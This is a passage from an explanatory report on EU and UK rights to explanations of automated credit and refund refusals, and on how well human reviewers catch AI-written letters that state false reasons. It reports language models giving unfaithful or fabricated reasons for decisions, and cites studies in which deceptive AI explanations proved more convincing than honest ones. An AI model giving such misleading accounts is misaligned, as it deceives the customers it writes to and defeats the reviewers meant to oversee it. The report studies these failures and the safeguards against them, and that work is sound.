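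The CJEU did not adopt that list. It ruled that people have a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and the company must explain the system even if it is complicated. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand how the system used the data.

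The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A formula alone does not meet this standard, because most people could not understand it. A detailed description of every step does not meet it either. The court reasoned that people can't express a view on a decision or contest it if they don't understand the reasons for it.

The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful to how the decision was made. If a language model guesses the reasons from an applicant's file, its explanation does not meet this requirement, however clear it is. A printout of the scorecard might be faithful but hard to understand, so a model that puts the correct scorecard entries into plain language could help a company give an explanation that is both faithful and understandable, as the standard requires.

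The court also suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The 620-point applicant's lender could write, "Without the recent missed payment, you would have scored 640 and received the loan." The lender should calculate this with the scorecard, not with the language model that writes the text.

Such a statement can be true but misleading. If an income of 300,000 euros would have added the missing 20 points, the lender could correctly tell her that she would have received the loan with that income. She might then conclude that she was refused because of her income, even though it raised her score. A reviewer would need to know which changes the lender tested and why it chose the one in the letter.

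The ruling gives consumers a right to a faithful explanation but few ways to check whether they have received one. CK noticed the contradiction only because someone with very good credit should not be refused a 10-euro contract.

Regulators and courts can check an explanation better than consumers can. A company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must show them to the authority or court, which then decides how much the consumer may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. An authority that has the scoring method can compare it with the explanation, but the ruling doesn't require a company to have an employee make that comparison first.

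### The Consumer Credit Directive makes the explanation part of a human intervention

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) has more specific rules for consumer loans. They apply when a lender's assessment of whether someone can repay "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". This covers cases where software doesn't make the decision alone, such as when an underwriter considers its score along with other evidence.

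The consumer then has a right to human intervention, which consists of three rights:

- to obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- to express her own point of view to the lender
- to request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan

According to the EU law's preamble, the explanation should also cover the "main variables", and a review need not end with the consumer receiving the loan. Lenders may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay it, so a reviewer can't approve a loan just to be generous.

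The credit directive is unusual in making the explanation part of the human intervention. The GDPR treats human intervention and information about the logic as separate rights, in separate articles. The directive's wording most naturally means that a person must at least take responsibility for the explanation, and probably be available to give it. This is the strongest argument in EU law for human involvement in the reasons themselves.

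A lender could read the provision more narrowly, as allowing a language model to write the explanation as long as a person carried out the review. The directive entitles the consumer to an explanation "from the creditor" and doesn't specify who must write it. The narrow reading fits the individual words, but it makes "human intervention" almost meaningless for anyone who asks only for an explanation. A court would have to decide which reading is correct.

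Even on the broader reading, the directive requires a person to become involved only after the consumer asks, so nobody has to check the rejection notice before the lender sends it. When a lender rejects an application, it must tell the consumer without delay and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. If the assessment used automated processing, the lender must also tell her so and explain her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. The notice doesn't have to state the principal reasons for the rejection, though a US adverse action notice normally must. If the rejection was based on a credit database, the lender must name the database and the categories of data it took into account.

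Suppose the applicant with 620 points receives a letter that wrongly gives her income as the reason. She can ask for an explanation before she presents her case, but the same model might write it from the same incomplete information and repeat the error. The directive requires lenders to document their procedures and keep the information they used about the consumer's finances, so the reviewer should have enough material to find the error. But it doesn't specify how independent or well trained the reviewer must be, or how quickly he or she must answer.

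The directive also covers many instalment plans, including small and interest-free ones. If software refuses to let the headphones customer pay the 180 euros in instalments, she may therefore have a right to an explanation and a review. The directive would give her neither right if the shop later refused her a refund.

### Which countries have implemented the directive?

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws. The European Union required member states to adopt these laws by 20 November 2025, a deadline most of them missed, and to apply them from 20 November 2026.

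The European Commission started a round of infringement cases on 30 January 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU unveils latest infringement package* (2026). The Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* lists 23 member states that had not notified the Commission that they had fully implemented the credit directive. The four not listed are Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia.

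On 1 October the Commission moved to the next stage of the procedure against Cyprus and 15 other countries (Κωστάκη, 2026, *Αιτιολογημένη γνώμη κατά Κύπρου και 15 κ-μ για μη κοινοποίηση μεταφοράς οδηγίας*). This suggests that at least seven countries had caught up or come close by then.

Austria implemented the directive through a new consumer credit act. In *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), the country's retail association, Handelsverband, welcomed protection against excessive debt but complained of high administrative costs just before Christmas. Spain had not approved its reform when the deadline passed, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026), a news report of 21 November.

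The delay matters because a consumer generally can't enforce a directive against a private bank. Spanish courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they can't create a review procedure that Spanish law lacks. Until the reform passes, a refused applicant in Madrid must rely mainly on the GDPR, which applies without national legislation. If an underwriter used a score but genuinely made the decision, that applicant may have no right to an explanation of the decision, while an applicant in Vienna does.

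### The AI Act adds a right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful" explanations of certain decisions that a company or authority bases on output from a high-risk AI system listed in the act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

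Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It does not list refunds or most customer complaints. A hand-written scorecard may fall outside the act entirely, because software that only follows rules written by people is not an AI system.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies even when a person makes the final decision, as long as she bases it on the system's output. This makes it broader than the GDPR's right to an explanation. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The credit directive normally provides one for ordinary consumer loans, so Article 86 is likely to matter more for decisions outside that directive, such as most mortgage decisions and life insurance pricing.

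People will be able to use it later than planned, because an EU agreement postpones the obligations for Annex III high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In February 2026, Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package* (2026), a law firm's overview, still gave the August date unless lawmakers agreed on a delay. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), and Parliament approved it in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

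Article 86 is in a later chapter than the obligations the Commission proposed to postpone, so a consumer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. Consumers probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

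People can oversee a system without reviewing each decision. For example, a lender could have two analysts monitor its scoring model, look at unusual cases and suspend the model if refusals suddenly doubled. A consumer can ask for an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, but that article does not give her the right to have either analyst reconsider her application.

Article 14 does not cover a separate model that writes refusal letters, because that model doesn't evaluate creditworthiness and so isn't high-risk on that ground. The analysts could do their job perfectly while every letter gave the applicant's income as the reason for refusal, even when it wasn't. If the lender also uses the letter-writing model to answer requests under Article 86, the answers must be clear and meaningful, but the act does not require human oversight of the model.

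### What BEUC wants from the guidelines

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (January 2026) asks the EU to issue guidelines on Article 86. BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations, wants companies to explain any automated decision that significantly affects a consumer, without waiting to be asked. It also wants a company that believes it owes no explanation to have to give reasons for its refusal within a short, fixed period.

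BEUC also wants to connect the explanation to the right to complain. Consumers would first request an explanation and could then report a suspected violation to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. The explanation should therefore be detailed enough to reveal problems such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight. BEUC derives this from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the court defined the explanation by what people need to exercise their other rights.

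Its argument for coordination with the GDPR is sound, because consumers shouldn't receive contradictory explanations depending on which law they cite. A lender could easily contradict itself if it answered one request from its scorecard and another using a model with no access to the scorecard.

BEUC's proposal for automatic explanations is harder to assess because it would help people who don't know they can ask, but would also greatly increase the number of explanations. If a lender refuses 100,000 people a year and 2,000 of them ask for an explanation, employees could check every answer. If the lender had to explain all 100,000 refusals, it would almost certainly use templates or a language model, and BEUC doesn't propose that anyone compare the text with the decision record.

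Guidelines may also be too weak for this purpose. Article 86 gives people a right to obtain an explanation, which suggests that they have to ask for it. Guidelines can't create a duty that the act doesn't contain. BEUC itself suggests that lawmakers consider changing the act if guidelines prove insufficient.

### The UK starts from permission

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Companies may now generally use software alone to make significant decisions if they have a lawful reason for using the data and put safeguards in place. Stricter conditions still apply if a decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

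The safeguards must give people information about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For a refused loan, these rights are much like those in the EU. However, the new articles don't define how much information is enough, so a lender might argue that "our software declined your application" is sufficient.

An applicant in the UK can still obtain meaningful information about the logic involved on request. But the CJEU decided *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* after the UK left the EU, so UK courts may take the rulings into account but don't have to follow them. A British lender could therefore try to answer a request with a general description of its scoring system. The UK also has no equivalent of the credit directive's right to a review, and lenders there have no general duty to give reasons for refusing credit.

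The safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone who judges this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. An underwriter's review is unlikely to count as meaningful involvement if they always follow the score. The government can specify in regulations what counts.

Under the phrase "in the taking of the decision", an applicant may lose rights when a lender gives its staff more power to review a refusal. Suppose software refuses a loan and an employee then checks the wording of the letter against the reason codes but can't change the outcome. The check may catch a false reason, but the employee isn't involved in taking the decision, so the applicant keeps her rights. If the employee can instead study the file and reverse the refusal before the letter goes out, the human involvement may become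 meaningful. The applicant would then have had a better decision process but would lose the right to demand a review afterwards.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, marked its earlier guidance as under review when the 2025 act passed, and it has planned new guidance and a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Its earlier guidance on AI required reviewers to be active and not just a token presence. They had to weigh the software's recommendation against all the available information and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

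These criteria fit the new wording well, but they concern the recommendation, not the text the consumer receives. In 2020, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute advised organisations to explain the reasons for an AI-assisted decision, the data behind it and who is responsible for it, among other things. That advice isn't legally binding.

Since 19 June 2026, UK companies have also had to acknowledge a complaint about their use of personal data within 30 days and then deal with it without undue delay. An applicant who suspects that an explanation is false could complain this way, but the company could use a language model to write its answer.

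### Three refusals compared

The rules produce very different results for letters that may look the same to their recipients. The table assumes that the member state has implemented the credit directive.

| Law | Loan refused by a model | Loan refused by a person, with a letter written by a model | Refund of 180 euros refused by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Explanation, human intervention and a right to contest | None of these, if the person really decided | Probably none |
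| EU credit directive | Explanation and human review | The same, if a score or similar processing contributed | None |
| AI Act, Article 86, probably from December 2027 | Explanation, if no other EU law provides one | The same, if the person relied on a high-risk system | None |
| UK GDPR | Information, human intervention and a right to contest | None of these, if the person was meaningfully involved | Probably none |

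In the first case, suppose a model refuses the applicant with 620 points and the letter gives her income as the reason. In the EU, she can demand an explanation of the procedure actually used, and a consumer lender must also review the assessment if she asks. The letter isn't a decision, so she can have its reason corrected only because a model made the decision it explains.

Now suppose an underwriter reads the applicant's bank statements, uses no score and refuses her because her job is temporary. The language model receives only the outcome and again gives her income as the reason. This reason is just as false, but the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply because a person decided. The credit directive probably doesn't cover this refusal either. It requires lenders to explain the logic of "automated processing", and although that term could literally include opening her file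 on a computer, opening a file involves no logic to explain.

She still has some general privacy rights, which apply whoever made the decision. Companies must keep personal data accurate, and people can ask for a copy of their data and have errors corrected. In 2017 the CJEU ruled that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. By analogy, she may be entitled to see the underwriter's note about her temporary job and to have a false reason in her file corrected. The lender could cite the court's 2014 ruling that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data. Even if she wins, she can have the record corrected but has no right to a new decision.

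Whether Article 22 covers the headphones refund depends on whether losing 180 euros is significant enough. The phone contract in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* cost only 10 euros a month, but the CJEU was not asked whether the refusal was significant, and being unable to get a phone contract can affect daily life more than the price suggests. In a closer case from 2021, an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to software that deducted money from the earnings of drivers for Ola, a ride-hailing company. The customer could argue that the shop's software similarly took away money she was owed under a contract.

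The argument is weaker for her because the drivers depended on their earnings, while most people can manage without a refund for headphones. It might succeed if the customer were in financial difficulty or the purchase were much more expensive. Otherwise she has no right under these laws to an explanation of the refusal or to human intervention, even though a model refused the refund and wrote the false sentence about signs of use.

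## Do human reviewers catch wrong explanations?

A right to human review helps a customer only if the reviewer notices the mistake. In experiments, people who check AI advice miss many of its errors, and a fluent explanation often makes them more willing to accept wrong advice. They do better when the explanation points them to evidence they can look up. Hardly any of these experiments test whether people can recognise a stated reason that isn't the real one, which is probably harder. Review on request is also limited because few people ask for it.

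### What can a reviewer judge from the file and the letter?

A reviewer needs different information to check whether a decision is right, whether the letter gives the real reason for it, and whether the customer will understand the letter.

An employee at the headphones shop who has the order, the customer's emails and the return policy can work out whether the shop owes her a refund. He can also see that the letter is clear, since "signs of use" is hard to misunderstand. But he needs the decision record to tell whether the letter gives the real reason.

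Reviewers can catch some false reasons because they conflict with the file. If a letter cites three missed payments and the file shows none, the reviewer can reject the letter without checking the decision record. But a fact in the letter can match the file and still have played no part in the refusal, and a reviewer who agrees with the refusal has little reason to look further.

Most experiments give participants a case and some AI advice, then measure whether they decide the case correctly. They don't measure whether participants catch wrong explanations. The results are still relevant, because a reviewer who finds an explanation convincing is less likely to open the decision record.

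### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, although researchers had hoped explanations would help people notice its mistakes. The participants worked on product reviews and questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve their joint performance with the AI. A later meta-analysis of more than 300 effect sizes, quoted in Big Medium's blog post *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, also found that explanations made no significant difference to joint performance.

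Language models have made explanations more fluent, and the clearest evidence of the risk comes from lending. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy, based on 11 facts about each. After deciding, participants saw the AI's recommendation, which was right in seven of ten cases, and could change their minds. One group saw only the recommendation. Another could open a dashboard with SHAP values and other analyses of the scoring model, and a third could question a GPT-4 agent that put such analyses into words. Two more groups used scripted chatbots.

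When participants had first decided correctly and the AI then gave wrong advice, those without explanations kept their correct answer 57% of the time on average. Those with the dashboard kept it 29% of the time, and those with the GPT-4 agent 11%. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, partly because people with explanations also tended to accept correct advice more often.

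People who used the agent spent the most time on the study, averaging 62 minutes compared with 22 for the group without explanations, so haste doesn't explain their mistakes. The three factors they named as most influential in their own decisions matched the scoring model's main factors less well than those named by the other groups with explanations. This is the experiment's closest test of whether people know the real reason, and the most fluent explanations produced the worst result. However, the participants were not professional lenders, and the researchers added the agent group after registering their original plan.

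*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people predicted whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. All saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but their accuracy did not improve, because they also followed more of the wrong predictions. The persuasive styles did not increase reliance further. A company's model can therefore have this effect on reviewers without being asked to write persuasively.

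These participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people can adjust their reliance when they get such feedback, but notes that this feedback may be rare in practice. For example, an employee who approves a false reason for refusing a refund will usually not be told that it was false.

Explanations are sometimes less harmful. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice that combined several kinds of data. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not make people better at spotting wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

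An explanation may weaken a review by drawing attention away from the material being reviewed. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking and found that when participants had explanations, they looked more at those and less at the shift plan they were supposed to assess. Their acceptance rates did not change significantly. A reviewer of refusal letters could similarly spend her time on the stated reasons and neglect the order or loan file.

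### Doctors who checked AI-written replies

The closest experiment to having a person check AI-written messages before they are sent comes from medicine. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors could edit every draft before "sending" it, but on average they failed to correct two thirds of the faulty ones, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, PcMED Project's summary of the study. Only one doctor addressed all four. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy.

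The study was small and simulated, and it did not compare these doctors with colleagues who wrote their own replies. It also tested them on medicine, where their training can help them recognise wrong advice. An employee who checks a refusal letter depends instead on the decision record. With the record open, the employee's task is much easier than the doctors', because the employee only has to notice that "return period expired" and "signs of use" are different reasons.

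### When do explanations help people find errors?

Explanations help most when readers can check them against something in front of them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared visual puzzles with LSAT questions. In the first puzzle study, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

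The LSAT questions produced the opposite result. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw a language model's explanation corrected 47.5%. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with the explanation and 48.5% without it. The AI alone got six of ten questions right (60%).

A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to test the argument. A reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text and find the one that doesn't follow. In a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate a description back into shapes. The two tests also used different language models, and each LSAT group had only 20 people, so the type of task may not fully account for the difference. Even with the best support, people missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

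*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence, from consumer debt cases. When someone does not respond to a debt collector's lawsuit, a California court can enter a default judgment, but only after checking that the collector has met several legal requirements. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had them check real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. For half of the reviews, the students had an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each requirement and a short explanation with quotations from the case file.

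The assistant used a language model to pick out passages for its explanation, and software then searched for them in the original documents. The explanation could include only passages that the software found. The students could open the page and read each passage for themselves.

Students with the AI assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and worked about 26% faster. They rejected 94% of requests in which a collector asked for more money than its original complaint allowed, compared with 61% for students working alone, although there were only 18 such cases. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation that unaided students would have avoided, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

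In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a clearer screen for people who check AI agents' work. The screen helped reviewers find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Other helpful designs give reviewers information about the AI system itself or select what they see. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made simulated parole decisions. Charts of the AI's overall bias made their decisions fairer but did not stop them from relying on its recommendations. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an algorithm selected which of a language model's analyses people saw in each case. People who saw these selections predicted incomes and reoffending more accurately than any other group.

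These successes mostly concern whether a decision is right. A quotation from the file doesn't prove that a stated reason is the real one. The headphones letter could correctly quote the customer's sentence about opening the box, with a link to her email, and still give the wrong reason. The link would have to lead to the decision record to help a reviewer judge faithfulness.

### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

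Weak review may be worse than useless if it persuades people to accept a faulty system. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes this argument from a survey of 41 policy documents. It has four steps:

1. Policymakers allow governments to use error-prone algorithms in serious decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. This condition protects the public only if the person can recognise the algorithm's errors and correct them.
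3. Most research indicates that people can't do this reliably.
4. The errors therefore remain, while the promise of oversight reassures the public and moves the blame from the leaders who chose the system to the employees who operate it.

Green concludes that human oversight policies can legitimise faulty algorithms without fixing them. He considers rules on "solely" automated decisions especially weak because an agency can avoid them by adding an employee who approves everything. Under a right to review after the decision, the person harmed must request the review, and many people lack the knowledge or means to do so.

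Giving people the authority to override an algorithm doesn't ensure that they use that authority well. Green cites police in London who tested live facial recognition and judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but frequently to detain people whom the tool recommended for release. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score.

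Some evidence, however, suggests that reviewers can catch errors. Green acknowledges an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The law students' results, published five years later, also show that people can catch most of an AI's mistakes under good conditions.

Defenders of human review can also question how well laboratory results apply to real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the research for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks, disconnected from overseers' actual work. This is a fair objection to studies in which members of the public assess a few loans, since an experienced underwriter knows more than they do. But she may also have less time. Worledge and colleagues estimate that attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend four minutes on each default judgment, less than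 half the time the students had.

That court shows that a human check may achieve little even without AI. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment and found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. The court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds they studied. Green could cite this as evidence that human oversight reassures people without correcting errors. Defenders of review could reply that the attorneys were overworked and that the students, who had more time, a checklist and a good tool, did better.

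*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) develops this reply and treats oversight as a problem of organisational design. It recommends that reviewers form their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation, give reasons whether they agree or disagree, and have enough time to think. It also recommends that organisations audit a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI.

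The loan experiment casts doubt on the first of these measures. Its participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, yet those with the GPT-4 agent still gave up nearly nine in ten of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. For refusal letters, requiring reviewers to write down why they agree looks more promising, provided that they have to cite the decision record and can't simply repeat the letter.

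Green's point about blame applies only partly to companies, because a shop remains legally responsible for a false letter even if an employee approved it. The shop may still discipline the employee and leave the system unchanged, though. Green's point about reassurance applies fully. If the headphones letter ended with "a member of our team has reviewed this decision", the customer would have more reason to believe the sentence about wear, although the employee might have checked only the spelling.

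Green doesn't want to leave decisions to algorithms alone. He proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in advance, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public then review and approve the plan. Private companies have no equivalent of this democratic approval, but they could produce the evidence by mixing letters that give reasons known to be false into a reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer catches.

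### How do customers respond to a reason?

Customers ask for a review only if they doubt the refusal, and reasons tend to reduce doubt. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) summarises research showing that people consider a decision fairer when they get clear, individual reasons for it. In that research, such reasons also narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions. A chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect. These studies measure how fair a decision seems, so a company could improve its fairness ratings by giving specific reasons, even if they were false.

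People can be persuaded by a reason that explains nothing. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. When they had only a few pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a plain request, and 94% agreed when the reason given was that they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was only that they had to make copies. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) calls this kind of reason placebic information, and notes that people may notice a missing explanation yet accept an empty one.

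*Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) recounts that when the stakes were higher, because the person at the photocopier had many more pages to copy, the empty reason no longer helped but the real one still did. By analogy, "your request does not meet our conditions" might satisfy someone who wanted 8 euros back for a phone case, but probably not someone whose mortgage application failed. A false reason for rejecting the mortgage would need some substance to be convincing, and a language model can easily supply it.

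The same paper describes a 2016 study of an algorithm that graded students' work, in which explaining the grading procedure increased trust but giving the specific details of the calculation reduced it. The loan applicant needs such details to check her letter, but a lender that chose its explanations to maximise trust might leave them out.

Evidence on whether a false reason stops people from seeking a review is mostly indirect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) found few direct studies of consumers who receive false information from a company's AI. In one related experiment it reviews, explanations made AI answers seem better, led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and increased reliance on wrong answers. Links to sources tended to reduce that reliance. General warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects,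 so a disclaimer at the bottom of a refusal letter would probably do little.

The review procedure also affects whether people accept a decision. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) reports that people consider an appeal less fair if the original decision-maker hears it. It also describes social media users who complained that they got no clear instructions for appealing, no reply and no access to a person. Someone who expects the same treatment from a lender may not bother to appeal.

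### How many wrong letters would a reviewer see?

Published figures on how often people challenge decisions vary widely, and none measures requests to review an AI-written reason. Worledge and colleagues report that people respond to only 6% of debt collection lawsuits in Los Angeles. Some of the unanswered claims were wrong. Their audit of 188 default judgments found that 4% should have failed entirely and 10% were for too much money.

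KFF, a US health-policy organisation, found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered. In Medicare Advantage, which is private insurance mainly for older people, patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and insurers reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part. The outcomes of these appeals can't be applied to denials that nobody appealed, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

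A simple calculation shows what low request rates mean for false reasons. Suppose a lender sends 1,000 refusal letters and 50 of them give the wrong reason. If 2% of recipients ask for a review, whether or not their letter is accurate, reviewers see 20 letters. On average, 19 of these give the right reason and one gives a wrong one:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 1$$

The other 49 wrong letters are not corrected. Reviewers would see three wrong letters at the 6% response rate from the debt cases, and about six at the Medicare Advantage rate.

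The 5% error rate is an assumption. For comparison, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that about 7% of frontier models' explanations of their own answers were so misleading that every model using them to predict the explainer's behaviour predicted incorrectly.

People don't ask for reviews at random, however, and a persuasive false reason could discourage them from asking. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people rated how much they believed true and false news headlines before and after reading an AI-generated explanation. The deceptive explanations were more convincing than the honest ones. An obviously false reason could instead prompt more people to complain.

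The next table uses invented request rates for the 50 people who received wrong letters. In every case, 2% of the other 950 request a review, which adds 19 reviews.

| False reason | Recipients of wrong letters who ask | Wrong letters reviewed | Wrong letters as a share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 0.5% | 0.25 | 1.3% |
| No effect on requests | 2% | 1 | 5% |
| Obviously false | 20% | 10 | 34% |

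Whether a customer can spot a false reason depends on what she knows. The headphones customer disputes the letter at once because she never used them, but the loan applicant doesn't know how the lender scored her income. Review on request is therefore likely to miss many false reasons about scoring.

A reviewer who sees a wrong letter may still miss the error. The doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. If the lender's reviewers missed wrong reasons at the same rate, the lender would correct only one letter in every 3,000 at the 2% request rate. If they read all 1,000 letters before they were sent, they would catch about 17 of the 50 wrong ones, but they would have to read 50 times as many letters.

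Selective complaints also give the lender a misleading picture of its system. When false reasons are persuasive, even a perfect reviewer would find only one wrong letter in about 77 reviews, although one in 20 letters the lender sent was wrong.

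## Which safeguards have regulators and firms proposed for the explanation itself?

Few customers ask for a review, so a company has to find most of the false reasons it gives by itself. The most useful safeguards check the letter's reasons against the decision record, while a language model writes the letter or just before it goes out. Researchers have described such checks in detail, but financial supervisors have mostly set general expectations for generative AI. Software firms promise that an employee who takes over a conversation will have its context, but they seldom mention the grounds for a refusal when they describe that context.

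### What do financial supervisors expect?

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies. They therefore cover a bank's letter-writing model even if it has no part in the decision, whereas Colorado's act and the EU's AI Act largely exclude such a model. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a bank also remains accountable for a model it buys from another company.

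The guidelines leave much to each firm because MAS wants controls in proportion to the risk. A bank might treat a letter-writing model as low-risk, and check it lightly, because it makes no decisions. The timetable is also slow. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert gives October 2027 for the oversight requirements and October 2028 for controls over the AI life cycle. In the draft guidelines, the life cycle controls included transparency, human oversight and testing, according to *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), an overview by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

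The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA, 2024) expects banks in the early stage of using generative AI with customers to let those customers opt out and request human intervention in a "GenAI-generated decision", as far as practicable. If a scorecard refused a loan and a language model only wrote the letter, the model did not generate the decision. The applicant could then only opt out, and she would have to do so before the letter arrived.

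Citibank, HSBC, JPMorgan and others contributed to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), which draws on more than thirty uses of generative AI at member banks. It lists invented content, weak human oversight and a lack of recourse among the main risks, and its controls include tools for output verification and quality assurance. But none of its seven categories of use, which include translation, coding and content creation, is specifically about explaining a decision to a customer. The two worked case studies are about summarising documents and generating code.

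The association published the handbook in March 2026, days after MAS released a toolkit with case studies from financial firms, according to another law firm's summary, Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. A bank that wants to check refusal letters can use the general controls in these documents, but it has to work out for itself what to compare each letter with.

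### Give the model only the recorded reasons

A company can stop most guessing by giving the language model the reason codes and telling it to use no others. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes such restrictions as the usual control in research on credit explanations. The headphones shop would pass on "return period expired" with the relevant dates, so the model would not need to search the customer's emails for a reason.

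However, the restriction controls only what the model receives. The two smallest models in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* often reversed a factor's direction even though the prompt stated it. They got most figures right, so a company that checked only the figures would have missed most of the errors.

The model also can't report a reason that the decision system never logged. Arunkumar examined every combination of facts that leads to a refusal under simplified versions of US benefit rules. Two or more reasons applied in 2,176 of 3,108 combinations for food assistance and in 3,246 of 3,428 for student aid. These counts show how easily reasons overlap under such rules, though they are not shares of real applicants. A system that stops at the first failed test logs only one reason, so the company should make the system run every test and tell the model to include every result. In Arunkumar's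 experiments, asking for every rule helped all the openly available models that had room to improve.

### Compare the finished letter with the record

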